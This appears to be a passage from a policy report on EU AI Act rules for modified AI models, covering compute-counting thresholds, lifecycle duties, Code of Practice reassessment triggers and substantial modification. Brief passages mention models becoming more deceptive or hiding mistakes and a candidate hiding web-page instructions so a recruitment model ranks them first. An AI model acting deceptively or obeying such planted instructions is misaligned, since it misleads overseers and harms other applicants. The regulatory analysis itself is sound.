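With reinforcement learning, the choice between the two counts can decide the outcome. Suppose a company has the 70-billion-weight model generate 25 trillion tokens of attempts at programming problems and then trains it on the best tenth, 2.5 trillion tokens. This would be a very large run. Generating text takes only the two operations per weight needed to run the model, so the two parts cost:

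Generation: 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 1.05 × 10^24 FLOP

The modification is a sixth of the original compute if only the training counts, which puts the company below the threshold, and 72 percent if generating the attempts counts too, which puts it well above. The Commission lists the generation of data separately, under cumulative compute, which suggests that the narrower count leaves it out. It could still argue that the attempts contribute directly to the updates, since there would be nothing to learn from without them.

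On the cumulative count, the original and the modification total about 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, so the law presumes that the modified model carries systemic risk. The company could therefore take the model past 10^25 FLOP on this count while staying below the one-third threshold on the other. This widens the gap in responsibility described in the previous section, which would affect only originals above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP if both thresholds used the same count. One way to close the gap is to apply the cumulative count to the modification as soon as the modified model qualifies as a systemic-risk model. Paragraph 118 allows that reading, though it does not specify whether the relevant status is that of the original or the modified model.

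Composer 2 probably exceeds the threshold whichever count is used. Generation accounts for 77 percent of the run in this example, less than the roughly 89 percent Cursor would have to exclude to get below the threshold.

In distillation, most of the relevant compute may never enter the calculation. Suppose a company takes the 70-billion-weight model and trains it on 10 billion tokens of answers from a teacher with 700 billion weights. The training takes 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Generating the answers takes another 1.4 × 10^22, more than three times as much, because the teacher is so much larger. Even with both included, the modification is 115 times below the threshold. The teacher's own training might have taken 10^26 FLOP, but none of it counts. (A student that starts from random weights is not a modification of anything, and its developer is the provider if the student itself is a general-purpose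 model.)

### The permitted error

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider judges it accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. It allows this margin mainly because providers sometimes have to estimate compute before training has finished. The margin has a larger effect on the one-third rule than on a fixed threshold such as 10^25 FLOP, because the rule divides one estimate by another.

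Let r be the reported ratio, the modification's compute divided by the original's. The true compute of the modification may be anything from 0.7 to 1.3 times the reported figure, and the same goes for the original. The true ratio is therefore between these two values:

(0.7 / 1.3) × r ≈ 0.54r and (1.3 / 0.7) × r ≈ 1.86r

The modification is certainly below a third if r is below about 0.18 (where 1.86r equals a third), and certainly above a third if r is above about 0.62 (where 0.54r equals a third). If the reported ratio is between 0.18 and 0.62, the modification could be on either side of a third. In the running example, that range is 2.7 trillion to 9.3 trillion tokens, and the nominal threshold is 5 trillion.

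The uncertainty will often be smaller than this. If the original developer has published an exact figure, only the modifier's estimate can be wrong, and the doubtful range shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.48. Errors can also cancel. A modifier that uses 6 × P × D for both amounts is in effect comparing token counts, so a mistake about the number of weights makes no difference. The worst case is more likely when the original developer used chip records and the modifier uses token counts.

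The guidelines have no rule for reported ratios in the doubtful range. Presumably the reported figure is used, which would give companies some room to choose a convenient one. A company could record 31 percent for a modification that took 40 percent of the original compute and still be within the margin. But it must document its method, assumptions and uncertainties, so the Commission could ask why it chose the lower figure.

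### Modifications that the count misses

A company can change a model substantially with little compute that counts toward a threshold, and sometimes it will do so for reasons unrelated to the law, such as distilling a model to save money. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less training compute. One small model, MiniMA, used one-fiftieth of the compute its teacher did. These results come from small models of 2023 and 2024, and the experiments were not designed to measure the saving, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out.

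Model expansion also lets a modifier get a larger improvement from the same number of operations. A developer adds new, untrained weights to an existing model and trains the larger model, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76 percent, depending on the method. The Commission's cumulative count includes the compute used to train the reused weights, but neither count corrects for the reduction.

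Some modifications take no training compute. A company can have a model reason for longer before it answers, or generate a hundred answers and select the best. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that existing threshold laws do not address the compute used to run a model. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise require 10^26 FLOP of training might require only 10^24 if the developer uses enough compute on each answer. A modifier that improves a model in this way has added training compute equal to zero percent of the original, however much better the product becomes.

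Other gaps mainly help a company that wants to avoid the rule. It can plan a training run of 4.9 trillion tokens instead of 5.1 trillion. It can divide the work into rounds and treat each as a separate modification, although the Commission would probably add them up, as the previous section explained. It can also publish its synthetic data, because the compute used to generate publicly accessible data does not count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that every definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive to design training that technically complies but defeats the rule's purpose.

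Companies report their own compute figures, so it is difficult to detect inaccurate reports or attempts to stay below a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews compute rules in three jurisdictions and finds that none has an independent technical way to check a reported figure or to tell whether a company has used distillation, fine-tuning or divided training to stay below a threshold.

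### Proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission published the one-third rule. They addressed thresholds for a model's total compute (10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in a US executive order that has since been revoked), but most of their proposals could be adapted to modifications.

One proposal would count fine-tuning towards the US threshold once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Counting the total would stop a company from splitting its own training into rounds to stay below 15 percent, and would be easy to apply because a company has records of its own runs. Combining the work of unrelated companies would be much harder to justify.

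The figure of 15 percent comes from a calculation about loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that loss varies by about 1 percent by chance, so a fall of 2 percent is the smallest that anyone could reliably detect. They then take a scaling law, a formula that relates loss to compute, from the 2022 Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, and find how much extra compute produces that fall:

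0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The result is 14.4 percent more compute, rounded up to 15 percent. In the running example, this would lower the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to 2.25 trillion.

This derivation is weak because it assumes that more compute can remove all of the loss. In the Chinchilla paper's fitted equation, most of the loss is a constant that compute can't reduce, because nobody can predict text perfectly. By that equation, the 70-billion-weight model would need about eight times its original data to reduce its loss by 2 percent, so even a modification using a third of the original compute would be too small to make a detectable difference on this measure.

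But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can improve greatly at one kind of task while the average barely changes. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method, UL2R, that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the pre-training compute. So the calculation doesn't justify either 15 percent or a third as the threshold for a significant change.

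One of two proposals for distillation is to regulate a student model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This would cover a company that trains a very large model in private and sells only a small copy. It would also cover many harmless products, since anyone who fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand answers from a leading chatbot has used a teacher above the threshold. The student's developer often cannot find out how much compute went into the teacher. The Commission instead excludes the parent model's training altogether.

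The other proposal is to lower the thresholds for distilled models about tenfold, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU, to reflect the compute that distillation saves. A tenfold saving is the upper end of what Pistillo and Villalobos found, so the lower threshold would be too strict for many models. It would also do little about modifications. Applied to the one-third rule, it would reduce the threshold in the running example to 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still more than eleven times the compute of the distillation job described above.

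Pistillo and Villalobos also propose converting extra compute per answer into an equivalent amount of training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer is equivalent to about 100 times more training compute. They concede that the conversion varies between tasks, and that mathematics and coding would be hard to police because even fairly small models can be competitive there when they use a lot of compute per answer. Another problem is that a customer can often change the compute per answer between questions, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one question and below it for the next.

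An absolute limit would avoid the problems of dividing one estimate by another, because a modifier would not need to know anything about the original's training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, one of which has a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, meaning all training after the pre-training run. In the running example, that is 1.6 percent of the original compute, or enough to train on about 240 billion tokens. However, the limit is part of a proposed prohibition. As a trigger for paperwork, it would bring back the dependence on model size that the Commission's relative threshold removes.

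Erben and colleagues focus on checking the compute figures that companies report. They recommend that companies report estimates from both formulas, because a large difference between the two would justify questions. If a modifier of the 70-billion-weight model reports 1 trillion tokens, its chip records should total roughly 240,000 H100-hours. If they total a million, the company may have generated a lot of synthetic data, or trained more than it reported. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would expose false figures, but they would not catch a company that distils while following the counting rules exactly.

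### How much compute goes into post-training

How often modifiers will reach the one-third threshold depends on how much compute is worth using after pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01 percent. But they took those figures from a 2023 paper, written before developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach models to reason.

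Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. That figure is a share of the total, whereas the one-third rule compares the modification with the original model alone. A modification that uses a third of the original compute makes up a quarter of the combined total. R1's 20 percent share corresponds to 0.25 times the original compute, so another company that had done the same work on DeepSeek's base model would have been below the threshold, but close enough that a 30 percent error in the estimate could change the result.

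Cursor's reported shares for Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, about 75 and 85 percent of the total, are far above a quarter. A trend line through these numbers would be misleading, since they describe two companies with different aims and may not count the same things. Erben and colleagues note that, of the companies building reasoning models at the time, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it divided its compute. Still, the figures make it plausible that a company that runs large-scale reinforcement learning on an open model will exceed a third, while one that fine-tunes on its own documents will stay thousands of times below it.

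This would be rarer under the narrower count, because that count probably excludes the generated attempts. The one-third rule doesn't apply to a developer that does the same work on its own model, as DeepSeek did with R1, no matter how much compute it uses.

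## When a developer updates its own model

Under the lifecycle rule in paragraphs 22 to 24 of the European Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins when its large pre-training run starts, and it legally remains the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards. The rule applies both before and after release, and whether the provider does the work itself or hires a contractor.

The Commission describes that run as the foundational one, on a large amount of data, but gives no figure for "large".

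### Several products, one legal model

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model once and sells four products made from it over the next year: a chat assistant, a version that reasons at length before answering, a version for programmers and a compressed version for phones. Under the lifecycle rule, all four count as one model even if they have different names, prices and safety test results. The developer keeps one set of documentation up to date for them.

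The guidelines are less clear about what happens when a developer goes back to pre-training. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) reads them as making an exception for a new large pre-training run, which would create a new model. That must be right if the developer starts again from random weights. But suppose the developer of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier examples keeps its weights and trains them on another 15 trillion tokens of general text, doubling the training compute. This could be read as a second foundational run, because it uses a huge amount of data to build general capabilities, or as "subsequent development" of an existing model, which the guidelines treat as part of the same lifecycle. The text probably favours the second reading slightly.

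The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to separate one model from another. This suggests that some student models belong to their teacher model's lifecycle, even though a student trained from random weights would seem to have its own pre-training run.

### The threshold that the Commission dropped

The European Commission had earlier planned to count some of a developer's own updates as new models. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an April 2025 working paper, divided a developer's output into "distinct models" and "model versions". Another large pre-training run or a large enough modification of an existing model would have produced a distinct model.

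The paper's thresholds were also a third of something, but not of the original model's compute. They were a third of the compute at which the law starts to apply:

- For the duties of all providers, the threshold was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, a third of the 10^22 FLOP that the Commission then proposed as the mark of a general-purpose model.
- For the systemic-risk duties, it was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25. Above that, the AI Office would have presumed a significant change in systemic risk.

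These thresholds were very low for a large developer. Training the 70-billion-weight model on about 8 billion more tokens would have passed the lower one, although this would have used only about 0.05 percent as much compute as the original training. Eighty H100 chips could do it in a day. For a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the higher threshold is about 1 percent of the original compute.

A distinct model would have needed its own documentation, summary of training content and systemic-risk assessment. A new version would have needed only updates to the existing documentation and summary, and possibly a new risk assessment.

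The final guidelines made the threshold relative to the original model and applied it only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarizes the result for original providers as "never a new model". The working paper had warned that this part was especially likely to change.

The Commission does not explain why it dropped the threshold for original providers. It comes closest in paragraph 23, where it says that developers work iteratively and use techniques such as distillation, merging and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits). This makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, so the Commission interprets "model" broadly. That is a fair description of how developers work, but other companies use the same techniques, and the Commission kept a threshold for them.

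A better argument for the difference is that the one-third rule determines whether a company that changed a model becomes responsible for it. The original developer is already responsible, so no threshold is needed. This argument doesn't settle which duties start again after an update or which tests the developer has to repeat.

The Commission also dropped a provision that would have solved a problem described earlier, in which a modifier takes a model past 10^25 FLOP while using less than a third of the original compute. Under the working paper, the modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if the original and added compute together exceeded 10^25 FLOP and it knew, or should have known, the original amount. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would otherwise have assessed the systemic risk, because the original developer had no duty to. That reasoning still seems sound,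 and the final guidelines do not address it.

### Models released before August 2025

The lifecycle rule matters most in practice for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whose providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Paragraph 109 of the guidelines applies this deadline to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". The July 2026 amendments postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this date, according to Mayer Brown's summary.

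A developer could therefore release a model in June 2025, retrain it heavily in 2026, sell the result under a new name and still have no duties under the model rules until August 2027. A competitor that released an equally capable model in September 2025 has had those duties since release and has risked fines since August 2026. Until the transition period ends, developers have a reason to keep building on an old pre-training run instead of starting a new one.

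Law firms differ on how safe it is to rely on this. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* accepts paragraph 109 as written and calls it very welcome for the industry. Clifford Chance is more careful. It thinks the lifecycle rule supports an argument that updated models keep the transition period, but it finds the guidelines incomplete and advises companies to weigh all the relevant documents.

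Bird & Bird's reading of the guidelines is better, because paragraph 109 expressly mentions the lifecycle. The caution is still justified because the guidelines do not bind courts. The Act gives the extra time only to models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025". Under recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model, and the recital does not limit this to fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer. A judge could therefore decide that a heavily retrained version is a new model that came out in 2026 and does not get the extra time.

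If the guidelines are read literally, the transition period also covers models that become more dangerous during it. Suppose a developer released a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in early 2025 and adds 4 × 10^24 in 2026. The model now exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk. Normally the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission. If the transition period covers the whole lifecycle and all the duties, the developer can wait until August 2027. The Commission may not have intended this, but the guidelines contain no exception for models that cross the threshold during the transition period.

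Even after the deadline, providers of older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn anything if their past training can no longer be made to comply with copyright rules. They also do not have to recover information about old training data if that would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify such gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary.

### The same training by two companies

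The law can treat the same training job differently depending on who runs it. Suppose someone trains an existing general-purpose model further, using half as much compute as its original training used. Another company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model and takes on a provider's duties, while the original developer would remain the provider and update its existing documents.

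If the model dates from before August 2025, the developer also keeps its extra time. The other company probably doesn't, in Clifford Chance's view.

For changes below the one-third threshold, the original developer has the heavier burden because it must keep its documentation up to date no matter how little compute an update used.

Compute also accumulates differently, because paragraph 31 requires a provider to track its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle. Ten small updates count towards 10^25 FLOP just as one large update would, so there is no need for a rule against splitting the work into rounds. If Moonshot had done the training that Cursor did for Composer 2, it would not have had a new model to register, but it would have had to add the compute to Kimi K2.5's total and notify the Commission if the sum passed 10^25 FLOP.

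### Continuous duties as a substitute

Defenders of the lifecycle rule can reply that the law does not need to identify when a developer's update creates a new model, because the developer's duties never stop. Paragraph 24 supports this by requiring the provider to keep the technical documentation current and apply the copyright policy throughout the model's life. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

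The reply is weakest for ordinary general-purpose models. Their providers must record how they tested the model and what they found, but the Act does not require them to run any particular test, before or after an update. Only the training summary has a fixed update schedule. According to Clifford Chance, a provider that trains its model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Copyright holders can use the summary to see what the model was trained on, but it does not show whether the model behaves differently.

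The reply also fails for older models during the transition period. A new-model trigger would have ended the extra time for a heavily updated model, but the continuous duties that are supposed to replace the trigger don't apply to such a model until August 2027.

For newer systemic-risk models, the answer depends on what continuous assessment requires in practice. The most detailed account is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its Safety and Security chapter describes how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have assessed the Code as adequate, so a company that signs and follows it can show compliance straightforwardly. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way and can expect more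 questions from the AI Office, including about its modifications.

### When the Code requires a new assessment

A signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office before it releases a systemic-risk model. The report describes the model, gives the test results and justifies the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

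Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, or will.
- The way people use the model, or build it into products, has changed materially.
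- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better test methods.

Propensities are what a model tends to do. The Code's examples include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to deceive, and harmful resistance to having the model's goals changed. Affordances are what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as using a web browser or controlling machinery. According to the Code, a model's capabilities, propensities or affordances may change through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute (the compute a model uses to produce its answers).

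This is much broader than a threshold based on training compute. A developer that gives an unchanged model access to a bank account, or lets it reason for ten times longer, uses no training compute but may still have to update its report. A change relevant to the model's alignment can also require an update, even if the model's abilities don't improve.

To update the document, the company must go through the full risk process it completed before release: identifying the risks, analysing them (which includes testing the model), deciding whether they are acceptable, and adding safeguards if they are not. It does not have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that still hold. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must carry out this process before a significant update as well as before a new model. In effect, updating a model can trigger testing and reporting as a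 new model would, although the Code does not call the result a new model.

The deadlines depend on what prompted the update:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update | Full risk process and updated report before the change reaches the market |
| The company learns of another reason, such as an incident | A reasonable time after learning of it |
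| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | An updated report at least every six months |
| The company has approved an update internally | Unredacted access for the AI Office within five business days |

If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company may send a short interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days late. Customers may therefore be using a changed model before the Office has seen the full report.

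Suppose a developer releases its best model in January with a complete Model Report. In March it fine-tunes the model to fix a formatting fault, and its tests show no material change, so it can release the fix at once. In May it wants to let the model operate a computer without supervision. That probably changes the model's affordances materially, so the developer has to finish the full process first. The six-month update is due in November, six months after the May report, and must cover every change since May, even if none was material alone.

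The six-month update is a good safeguard against gradual change, because a company cannot avoid it by splitting a large change into many small ones. A company may skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. The Code does not say "materially" here. A company may also skip it if a more capable model is due within a month. But the rule covers only the company's most capable models, so a cheaper model with far more users can change gradually for longer without an update.

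### Who decides what is material

The Code's glossary does not define "material", so the company is the first to judge whether its own change is material. Its evidence comes largely from lighter, often automated tests that it must run throughout the model's life. Each company sets the trigger points for these tests, which the Code suggests could depend on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances.

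A company that tests rarely has fewer grounds to believe that anything has changed. It also has some reason not to test, because a full assessment is slow. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and a company that updates its model every few weeks cannot easily wait that long each time.

The AI Office can partly check this judgement, because each signatory must describe and justify its trigger points in a general safety framework and give the Office an unredacted copy. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those are not enough. How strictly companies apply "material" will probably depend on those discussions, which are not public.

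### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Some models qualify for lighter treatment because they closely resemble one that a company already considers safe. Appendix 2 of Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, gives the conditions. The company needs a safe reference model, which must either have completed the full risk process or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The company must also know enough about that model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

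The other model is "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may ignore small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

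A model that qualifies does not need testing by independent outside evaluators. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-month updates. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

An update can qualify by comparison with an earlier version of the same model, because the Code treats each version separately when comparing models. This also limits the exemption for old models, which lets a version that was on sale before July 2025 serve as a reference without having gone through the full process. The lifecycle rule makes a 2026 version legally the same model as the older one, but that alone does not extend the exemption to it.

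The conditions are much stricter about capabilities than about propensities. The developer must measure capabilities on benchmarks, but for propensities it only has to be unaware of any worrying difference, and Appendix 2 does not require it to test for one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be more agreeable, and the model also becomes more likely to hide its mistakes, while its scores in chemistry and hacking stay the same. Unless the developer happened to test for honesty, the update could qualify as similarly safe. However, the Code requires developers to allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty, and a strict regulator could use that requirement to demand an honesty test.

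### The developers' own triggers

Before the Code existed, the largest developers already had rules for re-testing their models. Several of these rules used "effective compute", which combines the compute spent on a model with improvements in training methods. If a better method lets a developer get twice as much from the same number of operations, effective compute doubles while training compute stays the same.

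Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to allow for progress in fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, called for them after every twofold increase or major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

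These steps are large compared with the one-third rule. If the whole improvement came from extra compute, twofold, fourfold and sixfold increases would mean adding 100, 300 and 500 percent of the original amount, which is three, nine and fifteen times the Commission's threshold for other companies. But a developer with better methods could reach any of these steps with much less additional compute, so the company triggers could cover some improvements that a count of operations would not. The three-month intervals also covered progress that used very little compute.

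All three companies had revised their frameworks by November 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's version 2.2 of May 2025, OpenAI's version 2 of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 of September 2025. Anthropic's version 2.2 kept the fourfold increase, measured in areas relevant to the risks, but allowed six months of fine-tuning progress to accumulate instead of three. OpenAI's version 2 was closer to the Code's approach. It had no multiple and covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large capability gains, as well as significant changes in how OpenAI deployed a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

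Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.1 shows how such a trigger works for a minor update. The company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August. In its safety report for the update, it concluded that Opus 4.1 was neither four times ahead in effective compute nor the product of six months' accumulated progress. Its policy therefore did not require a comprehensive assessment, though the company still ran a range of safety tests.

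Under the Code, the company would have to consider whether the update had materially changed what the model could do, what it tended to do or what it had access to. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable would not have met Anthropic's effective-compute condition, and it might not have met Anthropic's other condition for up to six months. If the company had noticed the change, the Code would require it to complete the full process before releasing the update.

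## When a change to a high-risk AI system requires a new assessment in the EU

The Code of Practice requires a company to reassess a model when it materially changes what the model can do, tends to do or has access to. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems also depend on the effect of a change. If a company makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, the result counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. This test has no compute threshold, so a company can make a substantial modification without training anything, and even weeks of training may not count as one.

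### The four questions

Article 3(23), which the notes to *Article 96* reproduce in full, defines a substantial modification. It is a change to an AI system after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Together with Articles 25 and 43, this gives four questions about any change to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use:

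1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the first conformity assessment? If so, the change is not substantial.
2. If not, does it affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems?
3. Does it alter the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system?
4. Who made the change?

An unforeseen change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Whether the change is substantial determines which company has to carry out the new assessment.

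The requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act does not define "affected". *Recital 128*, on the European Commission's website, is slightly broader than the definition because it includes changes that "may affect" compliance. Its examples are a new operating system, which involves no training, and a new software architecture. Read literally, "affected" also covers improvements, since a more accurate system meets the accuracy requirement to a different degree, but it would be strange if every bug fix required a new assessment, and the usual test in EU product law is whether a change creates a new or greater risk.

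A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this use in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so what it writes there largely determines the intended purpose.

An original provider that substantially modifies its high-risk system stays the provider and has to assess the system again. Anyone else who makes such a modification becomes the provider, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. So does a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. The duty to reassess applies even if the company already using the system keeps the modified version to itself, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*.

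Under Article 43, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body for recruitment and all the other listed uses except biometrics. The same company therefore decides whether its change is substantial and, if it is, assesses the changed system.

### Systems that keep learning

Some systems keep adapting after release. A recruitment system might adjust its rankings as recruiters accept or reject its suggestions, and each adjustment could in principle be a substantial modification. Article 43(4) therefore exempts changes to these systems and their performance if the provider determined the changes at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

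The exemption covers only the changes the provider described. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, that these changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. For example, the documentation might allow a system to learn from recruiters' choices as long as it shortlists equally qualified men and women at rates within 4 percentage points of each other. If those choices push the gap to 7 points, the exemption no longer applies, and the provider would have to undo the learning or assess the system again.

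Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". A provider that retrains its system by hand once a year doesn't fit that description, but it doesn't need the exemption for continued learning, because under the general definition a change that it planned in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. The plan presumably has to be detailed enough for the provider to have assessed its effects, so a promise of "regular improvements" should not be enough. Medical-device regulators accept similar advance plans.

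### Systems already in use when the rules start

Older systems stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. This helps define the phrase, but the two concepts do not match well.

The definition of a substantial modification depends on whether the change was foreseen in the first conformity assessment, but an older system may never have had one. Read literally, the definition would treat every change to such a system as unforeseen, so even a routine update would bring it under the Act if the update affected compliance. That effect is hard to judge because the system may never have met the requirements. It probably makes more sense to compare the updated system with the system as it was on the day the rules start. A provider that wants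 to keep the exemption would benefit from recording before then what the system does, how well it performs and which updates are planned.

On changes of purpose, the wording also differs: the recital covers significant changes in "design or intended purpose", but *Article 111* covers only "significant changes in their designs". Suppose a company has sold exam-scoring software since 2026 and in 2028 starts selling the unaltered software for scoring job applicants. The company has to comply under the recital, but it could argue that it doesn't under the article, because the design has not changed. The argument looks weak, because it is hard to describe a product with a new purpose as the one that was already on the market, but the article is the binding text.

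### What the test takes from product law

The AI Act borrows the idea of substantial modification from EU product law, which the Commission explains in its Blue Guide of 2022. According to Schnurr, a changed product counts as a new one under the Blue Guide if it meets three criteria:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
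- The change creates a different kind of hazard or a higher level of risk, judged by the EU legislation that covers the product.
- Someone makes the product available or, where this is relevant, puts it into service.

This test is narrower than the AI Act's, under which an unforeseen change of purpose requires a new assessment even if the new use is no riskier. The Blue Guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The guide is not binding, but the EU's Machinery Regulation will make a similar definition law from January 2027.

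A new assessment can reuse earlier work, because the Blue Guide exempts unaffected aspects of a product from both new tests and new documentation. If a firm adds a separate video component to a CV-ranking system and leaves the ranking component unchanged, it could probably keep the old results for the ranking.

This rule is harder to apply when the change is to a neural network's weights, because the model may use the same weights for many different tasks. After retraining, the provider often cannot tell which earlier test results still hold without repeating at least some of the tests.

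The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, defines "substantial modification" in nearly the same way as the AI Act. The Commission has already drafted guidance on how that definition applies to software updates. According to Schnurr's description of the draft, whether an update counts as a substantial modification depends mainly on whether it introduces new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The company considers, for example, whether the update enables new kinds of attack or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks.

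This method gives fairly clear answers in some cases involving AI. Suppose a vendor connects its recruitment system to the web to look up candidates' published work. A candidate could then hide instructions on a web page telling the model to rank that candidate first. The update would be substantial unless the vendor had anticipated this kind of attack. A patch that only fixes a fault in the log-in page would not be substantial. But the Cyber Resilience Act deals only with security, so its guidance is little help in deciding how large a change in bias or human oversight has to be to count as substantial. Schnurr therefore recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds.

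According to Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the draft would treat anyone who makes or commissions a substantial modification as the manufacturer. Article 25 of the AI Act refers only to the party that makes the modification. If a retailer hires a contractor to retrain a recruitment system, the retailer is the natural candidate for provider, but the AI Act is less explicit about this than the draft.

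The Commission published the final guidance in July 2026, with 67 practical examples on substantial modification and other topics. The guidance is not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

### A recruitment system and its updates

Schnurr applies the AI Act's definition to a series of invented cases. The paper comes from a CERRE project that received support or input from several of the think tank's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The members are not responsible for its content, but companies that update their software often benefit from a narrow reading of "substantial", and some of the paper's recommendations favour one. The cases are still useful, partly because Schnurr leaves most of them unresolved.

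In the main case, a retailer buys a high-risk system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a defined list of competencies. The retailer's HR department uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion and feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, types of data the vendor never used to train or validate the model. The department also adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates and recommends whether they suit the job.

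Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate the changes. That seems right on both grounds. Promotion is a different listed use from recruitment, so the purpose has changed. The new data and the video feature could also easily affect accuracy and bias. The retailer becomes the provider and has to assess the system, even though it does not sell the system. The vendor stops being the provider of that system, possibly without knowing it, because the Act does not appear to require a modifier to notify the original provider.

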